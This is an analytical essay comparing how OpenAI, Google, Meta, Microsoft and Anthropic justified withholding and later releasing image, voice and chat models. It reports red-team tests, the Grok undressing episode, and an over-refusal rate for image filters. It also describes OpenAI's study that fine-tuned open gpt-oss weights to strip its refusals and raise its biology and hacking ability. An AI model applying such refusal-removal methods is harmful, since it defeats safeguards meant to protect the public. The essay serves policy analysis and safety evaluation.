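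The early steps followed OpenAI's stated plan. In May, Jang wrote that the company hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safety system. Users had by then made over 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. Even if users had shared every image, there would have been fewer than 450 confirmed violations. The figures are reassuring about these testers, but OpenAI had chosen the first of them for being trustworthy.

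The July announcement, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), also offered users extra credits at $15 for 115 requests and gave them the right to sell their images. OpenAI had called DALL·E a research project in April and made it a product three and a half months later, before Stable Diffusion was public.

Ending the waitlist in September was a smaller change than it seems, since DALL-E 2 already had more than 1.5 million users. OpenAI said in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) that "learning from real-world use" had improved its safety systems enough to allow wider access. It listed the same improvements it had announced the week before. If OpenAI was sincere, the path it had been following since May would probably have led it to open DALL-E 2 that autumn even without a rival.

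The change on faces is harder to explain this way. In June OpenAI had let testers share invented faces because of two new protections, according to Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*. The system refused to depict any public figure, not only political ones as before, and it blocked users from uploading a face to generate similar ones. In July OpenAI again listed the block on uploaded faces as a protection against deceptive content, but it removed the block in September.

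OpenAI said users had asked for the change. In a letter reported by Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022), it mentioned a reconstructive surgeon who used DALL-E to show patients possible results, and filmmakers who wanted to edit scenes with people in them. Other users missed being able to try hairstyles and outfits on themselves. OpenAI wrote that a better safety system had made DALL-E "ready to support these delightful and important use cases", as quoted in *OpenAI Starts Letting DALL-E 2 Users Edit Faces on Synthetic Images* (2022). Users could upload only pictures of people who had consented or pictures they had a right to use, but it was unclear how OpenAI would enforce this.

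OpenAI replaced a block that anyone could test with a consent rule and detection methods that it described only in general terms. The new methods may have been better, but outsiders couldn't tell. By then, anyone who wanted to fake a picture of a real person could use Stable Diffusion, which reduced the added risk of letting DALL-E users do it. OpenAI had publicly made a similar argument when it released the second GPT-2 model, but this time it cited users' wishes and better safeguards. The timing makes competition a plausible further motive, though the surgeon and the filmmakers could have made the same requests without Stable Diffusion.

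Google acted later and released much less. On 2 November, 72 days after Stable Diffusion's release, it announced two image demos for AI Test Kitchen, its app for trying out experimental AI. Users could invent a city in one and a monster in the other, according to 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022). Gizmodo's *Google Will Let You Experiment With Its AI Image Generator…But Barely* contrasted this with the more open approach of OpenAI and others. Limiting the subjects was itself a safeguard, and it fitted Google's stated worries, since Imagen's most serious flaws had appeared in pictures of people. The next day OpenAI opened DALL-E to outside developers, who could build it into their own apps. By then more than 3 million people were using DALL-E, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

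### Whether withholding DALL-E 2's weights achieved anything

That autumn, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that OpenAI had guarded its own model well but had still helped to cause the harm it feared. They credited the company's filters, bans and waiting list with keeping DALL-E 2 from producing offensive pictures, and knew of no clear case in which anyone had got it to make particularly offensive content. But OpenAI had also published a paper that described much of its method and showed that it worked. Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 had been a principal source of inspiration for its own model, which it released for anybody to download less than five months after DALL-E 2 appeared.

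Casper and colleagues also criticised OpenAI's long report on the risks of DALL-E 2 for hardly discussing imitators, even though others had already copied the company's language model GPT-3. They conceded that generators of offensive images were probably inevitable, but thought a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers more time.

Their criticism is that OpenAI kept the weights and the unfiltered model secret, but not the knowledge of how to build one. It does not imply that the company was insincere. The Brown University students had used the same kind of public knowledge to rebuild GPT-2 while its weights were withheld. Keeping the methods secret might not have delayed others much, because Google built Imagen and Parti in the same months, and other groups had been publishing work on such models for years.

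### Rules on real people from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI kept trying to block all pictures of public figures in its later DALL-E models. It stopped on 25 March 2025, when it built a new image generator into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users could now depict adult public figures, who could opt out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) called the new rule "more fine-grained" and said it would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. OpenAI still tried to block sexual deepfakes and realistic images of public figures who were minors, and it did not let users edit uploaded photographs of children.

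Jang, who by then led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, gave a fuller explanation in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that the company was moving from blanket refusals towards "preventing real-world harm", and that its staff should not decide what people may create or who is important enough to protect. She argued that developers tend to compare small everyday benefits with hypothetical worst cases, and rarely count what people lose when a tool refuses. She expected some readers to see the change as "OpenAI lowering its safety standards" and thought this unfair to the people who had worked on it.

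Jang's argument is mostly about values. She said that OpenAI had given too much weight to the harm from fake pictures of politicians and too little to the benefits, and that it now had more precise technical tools. She did not say that such pictures had become less harmful since 2022. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may also have faced pressure from rivals such as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which placed fewer restrictions on images.

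The technical tools were new, and this time OpenAI published test results. A request had to pass several checks. ChatGPT could refuse it. Classifiers then examined the text and any uploaded picture, and could stop the request before the program drew anything. Finally, a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies inspected the finished image and could withhold it. OpenAI tested the whole system on thousands of conversations in which hired testers had tried to get forbidden images, and 97.1% produced no violation. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use in sensitive areas, 93.2% produced no violation. In the testers' conversations, the system also refused about 14% of the requests that OpenAI's rules allowed.

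Six months later OpenAI was stricter with video. The *Sora 2 System Card* describes limited invitations for the new video generator and restrictions on uploading pictures of realistic people, much like OpenAI's handling of DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI would have had little reason to repeat its early caution if it had come to regard it as baseless.

By 2026 OpenAI was releasing products on the same day it published warnings about their dangers. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, said that the model's realism could, "absent safeguards", allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, including political and sexual ones. OpenAI's testers gave the model 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the standard mode, 685 of the resulting images broke the rules. The filters caught all but 27, reducing the share of prompts that succeeded from 22% to 0.9%.

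In September the successor, Images 2.5, let through 1.09% on a similar test, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). The improvement was not statistically significant. OpenAI also added an invisible watermark, developed by Google DeepMind, that helps others recognise the images as machine-made. The tests are OpenAI's own, and hostile prompts are rarer in ordinary use, but the results provide an estimate, missing in 2022, of how much of the danger the safeguards remove.

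### Whether the feared harm came

The first problem was sexual images. Users made pornography with the leaked copy of Stable Diffusion, including nude images of celebrities, according to Silicon Republic. Reddit soon banned several forums devoted to AI-made pornography for breaking its rules on intimate images made without consent. People had faked such images before, but the older methods needed many pictures of the victim, or time and skill. Casper and colleagues explained that users could now adapt Stable Diffusion to depict a particular person with as few as three to five photographs, and could also replace part of a real photograph while keeping the rest.

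The clearest measurements come from early 2026. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced there over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. A New York Times analysis of nine days put the number of sexualised images of women at at least 1.8 million.

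The two estimates differ partly because "sexualised" is a loose category. The campaign group included people in underwear or swimwear, and did not establish how many of the images showed real people who had not consented. But even a small fraction of 3 million would be many victims. In January xAI restricted the feature and said it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

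Grok was editing uploaded photographs of real people, which OpenAI had prevented DALL-E 2 from doing until September 2022. Developers therefore did not invent the danger, whatever their motives for opening their models later. The episode supports the 2022 warning that such models do serious harm when safeguards are poor. It does not show that OpenAI's own release was a mistake, because xAI's safeguards were much weaker.

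Evidence of mass political deception is weaker. Meta reported that in the major elections of 2024, AI-made content on political and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Fact-checkers miss a great deal, and the figure covers only one company's platforms, but it is not evidence of the surge some people had expected. Criminals were already using fakes before Stable Diffusion became public. In a survey by the software company VMware, cited by Silicon Republic, two out of three respondents had seen malicious deepfakes used in cyberattacks.

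Google gave bias as a main reason for withholding Imagen, and that worry also proved justified. When OpenAI tested its models in 2025 with prompts such as "a doctor" that mentioned neither sex nor race, DALL-E 3 depicted 86% of individuals as male and 90% as white, while the new generator depicted 79% as male and 67% as white. Companies had released image generators to the public long before they had solved this problem.

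### OpenAI's Voice Engine

Voice cloning raises a similar fear of impersonation. In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. The company used it for the preset voices in ChatGPT and in a service for developers, but did not let the public copy voices. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* says the company limited its use in ChatGPT to preset voices because of the new risks, and based those voices on real people it had selected. OpenAI had also shown an early version to senior policymakers in several countries to explain what was coming.

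On 29 March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine and said that only a few partners could use it. The company said it was being cautious "due to the potential for synthetic voice misuse" (quoted in FlowingData, 2024) and would decide later "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale". Unlike Google with Parti, OpenAI left open the possibility of never releasing the system. Jeff Harris, who worked on OpenAI's products, told TechCrunch that the company wanted to understand where the technology was dangerous and to "have mitigations in place for that". In the announcement, OpenAI also called for changes it could not make itself, such as an end to banks' use of voice recognition to identify customers.

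Critics doubted that OpenAI needed a trial to learn about the dangers. A commentator for GZERO Media pointed out that fraudsters had already imitated President Biden in automated phone calls, and that criminals were sending parents messages in their children's voices asking for money. The Biden calls, made in January 2024, told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* noted that American regulators banned AI-generated voices in automated calls in February. They later fined the political consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million.

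These cases confirm the hazard but make it less clear what OpenAI's caution achieved. The startup ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning since early 2023, so fraudsters did not need Voice Engine. But a commercial motive for secrecy also seems less likely, because OpenAI was giving up sales in a market where a competitor was growing fast, and it was already earning money from the same technology through preset voices. The announcement may still have served as publicity.

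By September 2026 OpenAI was offering to copy voices for eligible business customers, under the name Custom Voices. It said it limited access "to ensure safe use". According to OpenAI's instructions for developers, the customer has to supply a short sample for the model to imitate and a recording of the speaker consenting to the copy. This is a partial reversal, because OpenAI's hazard claim was about copying people's voices from short recordings and it now sells that ability, although the service may not run on the 2024 model.

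The safeguards match the danger fairly well. A criminal who has only a social media clip of the victim cannot supply the consent recording without faking it with another company's tool, and would also have to pass as an eligible business. Defences elsewhere were slower to appear. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that it terrified him that some financial institutions still accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity. The added safeguards therefore explain this reversal better than improved defences elsewhere do. Competitors had also gone further by then. xAI, for example, let users clone a voice from a recording of up to two minutes.

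### Voicebox, VALL-E 2 and VibeVoice

Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023. It could imitate a voice from a two-second sample, and Meta withheld the model and its code because of "the potential risks of misuse". Meta did publish a paper on how Voicebox worked, and described a classifier that could tell its output from real speech. Within six months, Meta put demos of a successor, Audiobox, online. Visitors could have the program speak in their own voice, but first had to read aloud a prompt that changed quickly, which made it hard to use a recording of someone else. Audiobox also added a hidden watermark. Meta had partly reversed its decision to withhold voice cloning, with safeguards against the misuse it had feared, but it still withheld Voicebox itself.

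Microsoft described VALL-E 2 in the summer of 2024 as its first speech model to match human speakers on standard tests. It called the model purely a research project, warned that people could use it to impersonate others or fool voice identification, and said it had no plans to put it in a product or give the public access. At the same time, Microsoft was selling a different voice-copying service to approved customers, who had to provide the speaker's recorded consent. Microsoft therefore objected to uncontrolled access, not to voice cloning itself. Neither Meta nor Microsoft appears to have released its withheld model since.

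In August 2025 Microsoft took the opposite course and published VibeVoice for anyone to download. It could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers and imitate voices from samples. Within weeks Microsoft disabled the project's code page, saying people had used the tool in ways that did not fit its stated purpose. The company gave no details of the misuse, so outsiders cannot judge how serious it was. Users had already copied the weights and code and continued to share them.

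Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2 because it could be used for impersonation, but a year later it published VibeVoice, another model that could copy voices, and then tried to withdraw it after discovering misuse. Publishing VibeVoice contradicted Microsoft's earlier caution more sharply than any of OpenAI's steps with DALL-E 2, because Microsoft could no longer check who was using the model or whose voice they were copying. Yet the withdrawal makes it hard to read that caution as a pretext. In December 2025 Microsoft published a smaller VibeVoice model with a fixed set of voices, so that people could not easily use it to copy someone else's voice.

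Voice cloning is harder to open safely than image generation because copying a real person is its whole purpose. An image generator remains useful if it refuses to depict real people, as DALL-E 2 did for its first million users. A filter can recognise a nude or a famous face in a picture, but a fraudster's request for money in a cloned voice sounds much like a genuine request from a relative. The developer therefore has to find out who is requesting the clone and whether the person being copied agreed. It can do this for customers of its own service, but not for people who have downloaded the weights.

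## Chatbots that Google and Anthropic held back until ChatGPT appeared

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced its first general-purpose chatbot nearly three years earlier, and Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022, but neither company released a chatbot for general use until March 2023. Google had warned mainly that its chatbots gave false, biased or offensive answers. Anthropic says it feared that releasing Claude would start a race among AI developers.

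### Google's reasons for withholding Meena and LaMDA

In January 2020, less than three months after OpenAI published the full GPT-2, Google announced Meena, a chatbot meant to discuss any subject. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) describes a test in which people chatted with Meena and judged whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on these two measures, compared with 86% for humans. Google put off the question of whether Meena's replies were true until later work.

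Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google was not offering a public demo of Meena because of the challenges of "tackling safety and bias". They didn't describe any particular harm. Google was also weighing whether to publish the model's weights and thought it might do so "in the coming months", but it appears never to have published them.

Google presented a more capable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021. Search Engine Land quoted its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying the company had worked to make LaMDA meet its "incredibly high standards on fairness, accuracy, safety and privacy". The following January, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) showed in *LaMDA* how far the chatbot still fell short of those standards. The model wrote several candidates for each reply, discarded those it rated as unsafe and ranked the rest. It could then look up its claims and rewrite the reply. In one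 conversation, it first drafted a false claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, then ran two searches and replaced the claim with the fact that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

Even with these searches, known sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims. When LaMDA played the role of Mount Everest in a test of its use in teaching, about 30% of its replies contained facts that the testers couldn't trace to a known source. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that LaMDA was "still far from" human performance on both safety and factual support. They had paid people to provoke it into bad answers, but most of them found only common problems. The researchers described their work as a recipe for eventually building product-ready versions.

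This was much better evidence than OpenAI had offered for its warning about GPT-2, because Google had measured the faults it was worried about. But Google did not say what scores LaMDA would need before the public could use it.

In August 2022 Google began a small staged release of LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, the app it later used for its image demos. Users could ask LaMDA to describe an imagined place, divide a goal into smaller tasks, or talk about dogs. Google said this version had undergone "key safety improvements", according to *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022). Neowin reported that Google still warned LaMDA could produce "harmful or toxic responses based on biases in its training data".

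Google also had self-interested reasons for holding back. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company was losing its lead to less cautious startups. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in Google's other products. Users would lose that trust because they got bad answers, so the harm to Google is connected to the harm to users. But reputational damage also depends on what people expect from a chatbot, and their expectations can change while the answers stay just as bad.

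Google would have had a reason to withhold even a chatbot that never made a mistake, because it could threaten the company's search business. Grant and Metz wrote in The New York Times that December that chatbots were poorly suited to showing advertisements, which had supplied more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee whose startup was building similar technology, told them that people who got a perfect answer would not click on any ads. This explanation comes from reporters and a competitor, and Google did not publicly give it as a reason.

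### From ChatGPT to Bard

Within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch, a council of senior Google executives met to review the company's AI projects. Pichai declared a "code red" and changed the plans of many teams. Google moved staff from several departments, including Trust and Safety, to work on new AI products. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left daily management in 2019, returned to advise on strategy.

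The New York Times obtained a slide presentation about these plans. According to its report, reprinted by Deccan Herald, Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. It gave priority to accuracy and safety in the search demonstration but set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to reduce hateful, dangerous or misleading output without expecting to prevent it. Google listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's main risks. The Times also reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, and had created a fast-track review called the Green Lane to speed approval by the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics.

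There is direct evidence that Google lowered its standards, whereas outsiders usually have to guess whether a company did that or improved its product. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told her team that December that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still have to score 100% on child safety, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, rather than the previous goal of 99%. Her remarks appear in Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

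On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, and gave it to trusted testers. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) promised to combine their feedback with internal testing so that Bard's answers would "meet a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness". On 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch, Google began letting people in the United States and Britain sign up for Bard.

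Google had asked employees to try Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted an internal message asking the company not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts wrong.

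In the most serious allegation, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled members of her team in March after they concluded in a formal review that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

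These accounts do not show how often Bard gave dangerous advice, because employees trying to break a chatbot will collect its worst answers and the complaints Insurance Journal quoted are not a representative sample. But Gennai confirmed in the reply that the reviewers had identified risks, and did not dispute that they had judged Bard unready.

### What had changed at Google

Google made real changes between the LaMDA paper and Bard's launch. It had another year of testing, the improvements it had announced in August, and more human feedback. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) described a limit on the length of conversations, alternative drafts of each answer, and a button for checking answers with Google Search. Google also displayed a notice that Bard was an experiment and would sometimes be wrong.

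Google did not publish figures for Bard comparable with LaMDA's 73.2%, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had become more accurate. Google built Bard on a much smaller version of LaMDA because it needed less computing power and could therefore serve more people. That choice may have made Bard less accurate, since Thoppilan and colleagues had found that larger versions gave better-supported answers, though another year of training may have made up for the difference.

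Hsiao and Collins admitted that chatbots like Bard could state false information confidently and reproduce biases and stereotypes. In their own example, Bard got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong. They said the next critical step in improving Bard was feedback from more people. This is a reasonable argument for a staged release, but it would have applied just as well in 2021. It also contradicts the earlier position that Google should deal with false answers before the public used the chatbot.

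After its launch, Bard still had the faults Google had warned about. In April the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that people could easily trick Bard into producing misinformation, according to Fortune (2023). A month earlier, Jack Krawczyk, who led work on the product, had told employees that Bard and ChatGPT were not good at basing their text on facts. Google had avoided replacing its search results with Bard's answers, which would have been the most dangerous use of such a model.

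ChatGPT reduced the risk to Google's reputation from releasing a chatbot. By then, millions of people had used a chatbot that made things up, so another one would surprise them less. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. The label also warned users, but only those who read it and took it seriously. Google also could no longer protect its advertising business by keeping chatbots from the public, and waiting now meant losing users to OpenAI and Microsoft.

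Google could have argued that Bard added little risk because people could already get false answers from ChatGPT. This argument is weaker for false answers than for tools that help criminals, because a criminal needs only one source. Bad advice does harm each time someone acts on it, so a second chatbot adds harm if it reaches new users. If Bard was safer than ChatGPT and mostly drew users away from it, total harm might have fallen, but Google published no evidence for this.

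Google probably believed its warnings. Its researchers had documented LaMDA's faults in detail, and one former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, even Google's engineers could find it hard to get access to the company's most advanced models. Product staff tended to mention Google's commitment to ethics when they explained why it had been slow to release AI. But when the commercial reasons for waiting weakened, Google released a chatbot with the same kinds of fault, which suggests that concern for users alone had not kept LaMDA from the public. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who had wrongly claimed in 2022 that LaMDA was sentient, predicted this in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, saying that Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA" if ChatGPT ever became a real threat.

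Pichai later defended Google's strategy, saying it had put product safety before speed, according to LatestLY. That fairly describes how Google handled LaMDA up to November 2022, but not what it did in the four months that followed.

### Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude

Anthropic explained its decision in *Core views on AI safety*, an essay published on 8 March 2023. The company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had now begun to deploy Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". Anthropic gave this account while explaining that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It also warned that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy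 systems.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Perrigo writes that Anthropic decided to withhold Claude in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT appeared, and continued its internal safety testing. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that releasing Claude early might have started an "arms race" and left too little time, and that withholding it was "very commercially expensive".

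These accounts agree, but they all come from Anthropic or its chief executive, and the earliest dates from when the company was already deploying Claude. Anthropic does not seem to have publicly warned in 2022 that releasing Claude would be dangerous, so outsiders cannot compare its reason for releasing the model with anything it said when it decided to withhold it. If it gave no warning, it also got no publicity from one. Many people concerned with AI safety later took the decision to withhold Claude as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money, but the company gained that reputation only after losing the chance to launch first.

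Anthropic also had no obvious commercial reason for the secrecy. It was a startup of about 50 people with no search business to protect, and a successful chatbot would have brought it customers and investors. Perhaps it did not realise how popular a chatbot would be, since few people expected ChatGPT's success. In that case, withholding Claude would have seemed less of a sacrifice in the summer of 2022 than it does now.

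By March 2023, Anthropic had stronger commercial reasons to release Claude. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had invested $500 million in the company, had collapsed in November 2022, and frontier models were becoming more expensive to train. A partnership with Google's cloud business, announced in early 2023, gave Anthropic some support, but it still needed income or further investment to stay near the frontier. It did not mention these needs when it explained the release.

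Anthropic may have improved Claude's safeguards during the year it spent on research. It had been developing Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges its own answers against written principles. But it explained the release by saying that other companies' models had come closer to Claude, and did not say that Claude had become safe enough to release. It also did not say how it had measured the gap or how small the gap had to be.

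### Starting a race as a hazard

Most of the warnings in earlier cases were about what users might do with a model, but Anthropic was concerned about how other developers would react to its chatbot. Safeguards do little to reduce this hazard. A chatbot that never gave a harmful answer might worry competitors even more, because customers would prefer it.

Anthropic was right that one company's release could push others to take more risk, and Google's reaction to ChatGPT is good evidence of this. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google sped up its reviews, lowered its standard for fairness and launched a product that its own reviewers reportedly considered unready. Releasing Claude first might not have had the same effect, since Anthropic was smaller and less well known than OpenAI.

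Withholding Claude can't have delayed the race by more than a few months. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut". He compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two people would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to betray the other. OpenAI had no agreement with Anthropic to wait.

Anthropic had kept Claude secret to prevent a race, which was no longer possible once OpenAI had started one. Its reason for releasing Claude was therefore consistent with its reason for withholding it, even if Claude itself had not changed. Google's reasons were not consistent in this way, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT did not make Bard's advice on scuba diving safer.

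The main evidence that Anthropic was sincere about not wanting to start a race is that it gave up a commercial opportunity in 2022 by holding Claude back. Its release of Claude in early 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, is weaker evidence. A rival's release removes the danger of starting a race, but it also gives any company a strong commercial reason to release its own model, so a sincere company and one using the race as a pretext would both have released then.

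A second release can also speed up an existing race. In December 2022 Google had to respond only to OpenAI, but by the following spring each developer had several competitors to watch. Some critics told Perrigo that Anthropic's frontier models increased dangerous competitive pressure despite its safety research. Anthropic's wording in 2023 partly allows for this, since it said the gap had narrowed, which implies that a model far ahead of its rivals would still have been a problem.

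In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which by some measures was the most capable model available to the public. Its explanation from a year earlier did not cover this release, because Claude 3 moved ahead of public models rather than catching up with them. Anthropic had not promised to stay behind, and it could argue that a small lead adds little to a race that several companies have already joined. But that argument would apply to almost every later release too, so fear of starting a race would no longer be much of a reason for Anthropic to withhold a model.

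By then Anthropic had adopted a different kind of limit, pledging not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safety measures. A rival's release could not satisfy that condition, although developers later added exceptions based on rivals' actions to some rules of this kind. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told Perrigo that such voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and that governments needed to back them with regulation.

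## OpenAI's open weights and reasoning traces after DeepSeek

OpenAI published no language model's weights for nearly six years after GPT-2. In September 2024 it began hiding its models' reasoning traces. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with open weights and visible traces. Within weeks OpenAI was showing users more of its models' reasoning, and in August it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. OpenAI had given safety and commercial reasons for its secrecy, and R1 weakened some reasons of both kinds.

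### Why OpenAI kept its weights closed

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3, a much more capable successor to GPT-2. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that few besides big companies could have run them. And OpenAI could cut off customers who misused its service, whereas with an open model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live and banned uses such as spam, harassment and deception.

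OpenAI wrote that selling access to GPT-3 "feels inherently safer" because nobody could predict what people would do with the model. It did not claim to have found a particular danger. Its argument for caution is reasonable, but it applies to almost any new model. It is also hard to call the argument a pretext, because OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it stopped publishing even the model's size and training method. Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. That week he also told The Verge that "flat out, we were wrong" about OpenAI's early openness, because he expected AI to become extraordinarily powerful (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

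A year later the US government asked for views on open weights. OpenAI (2024) replied that it had worked with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. But it also wrote that "even our most capable current models are not rated as especially risky". If GPT-4 was not especially risky, the much weaker GPT-3 was less risky still, yet OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights secret too. Safety therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI went on withholding old models, though it may explain why the company preferred to sell access to each new one.

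In the same reply, OpenAI said that before publishing a model's weights, a developer should test what malicious users could achieve by modifying the model, including by fine-tuning it. OpenAI also cited its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, under which it would not deploy a model with a "High" risk level unless safeguards reduced the risk. Because users can remove safeguards from open weights, OpenAI would have had great difficulty justifying open weights for such a model under these rules. Ten months before R1 appeared, OpenAI had thus set out something close to a condition for releasing weights.

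### From R1 to gpt-oss

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, Altman answered questions on Reddit. Asked about releasing weights, he wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Willison (2025) quotes the full answer, in which Altman added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that the matter was not OpenAI's highest priority. According to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*, he also called DeepSeek's model "very good" and expected OpenAI to have a smaller lead than in previous years.

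Altman did not say that open weights had become safer or that OpenAI had overestimated their danger. OpenAI did not cite a change in the danger when it announced an open model two months later, either. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that startups and developers wanted to adapt models to specialized tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that customer demand and OpenAI's shrinking lead, as well as DeepSeek, had contributed to OpenAI's change of position.

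In July OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests because nobody could take the weights back once they were out.

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and can run on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller one can run on a laptop. The larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models, on general reasoning tests. OpenAI had given up its blanket refusal to publish language-model weights, but it kept its most capable models closed and published none of the models it had been withholding. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company saw open models as "complementary" to its other products, according to Fortune (2025).

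### The worst-case study

Developers had usually tested open models by checking how often they refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that such tests cover only the released version, which attackers can alter. They therefore altered the larger gpt-oss model themselves, as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

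OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It soon refused almost none of them, and its general abilities did not suffer. This confirmed that the model's refusal training would not stop a determined attacker. The researchers then trained one version on biology, using specialist material and a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

They compared the altered models with o3, a stronger closed model from OpenAI, and with open models from three Chinese developers: an updated DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The framework defines High capability in biology as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so a model that performed worse than o3 was probably below it too.

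| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | 20% | Above | Below | About the same |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 80% for experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two | 1 point above | About the same as Kimi K2 |
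| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

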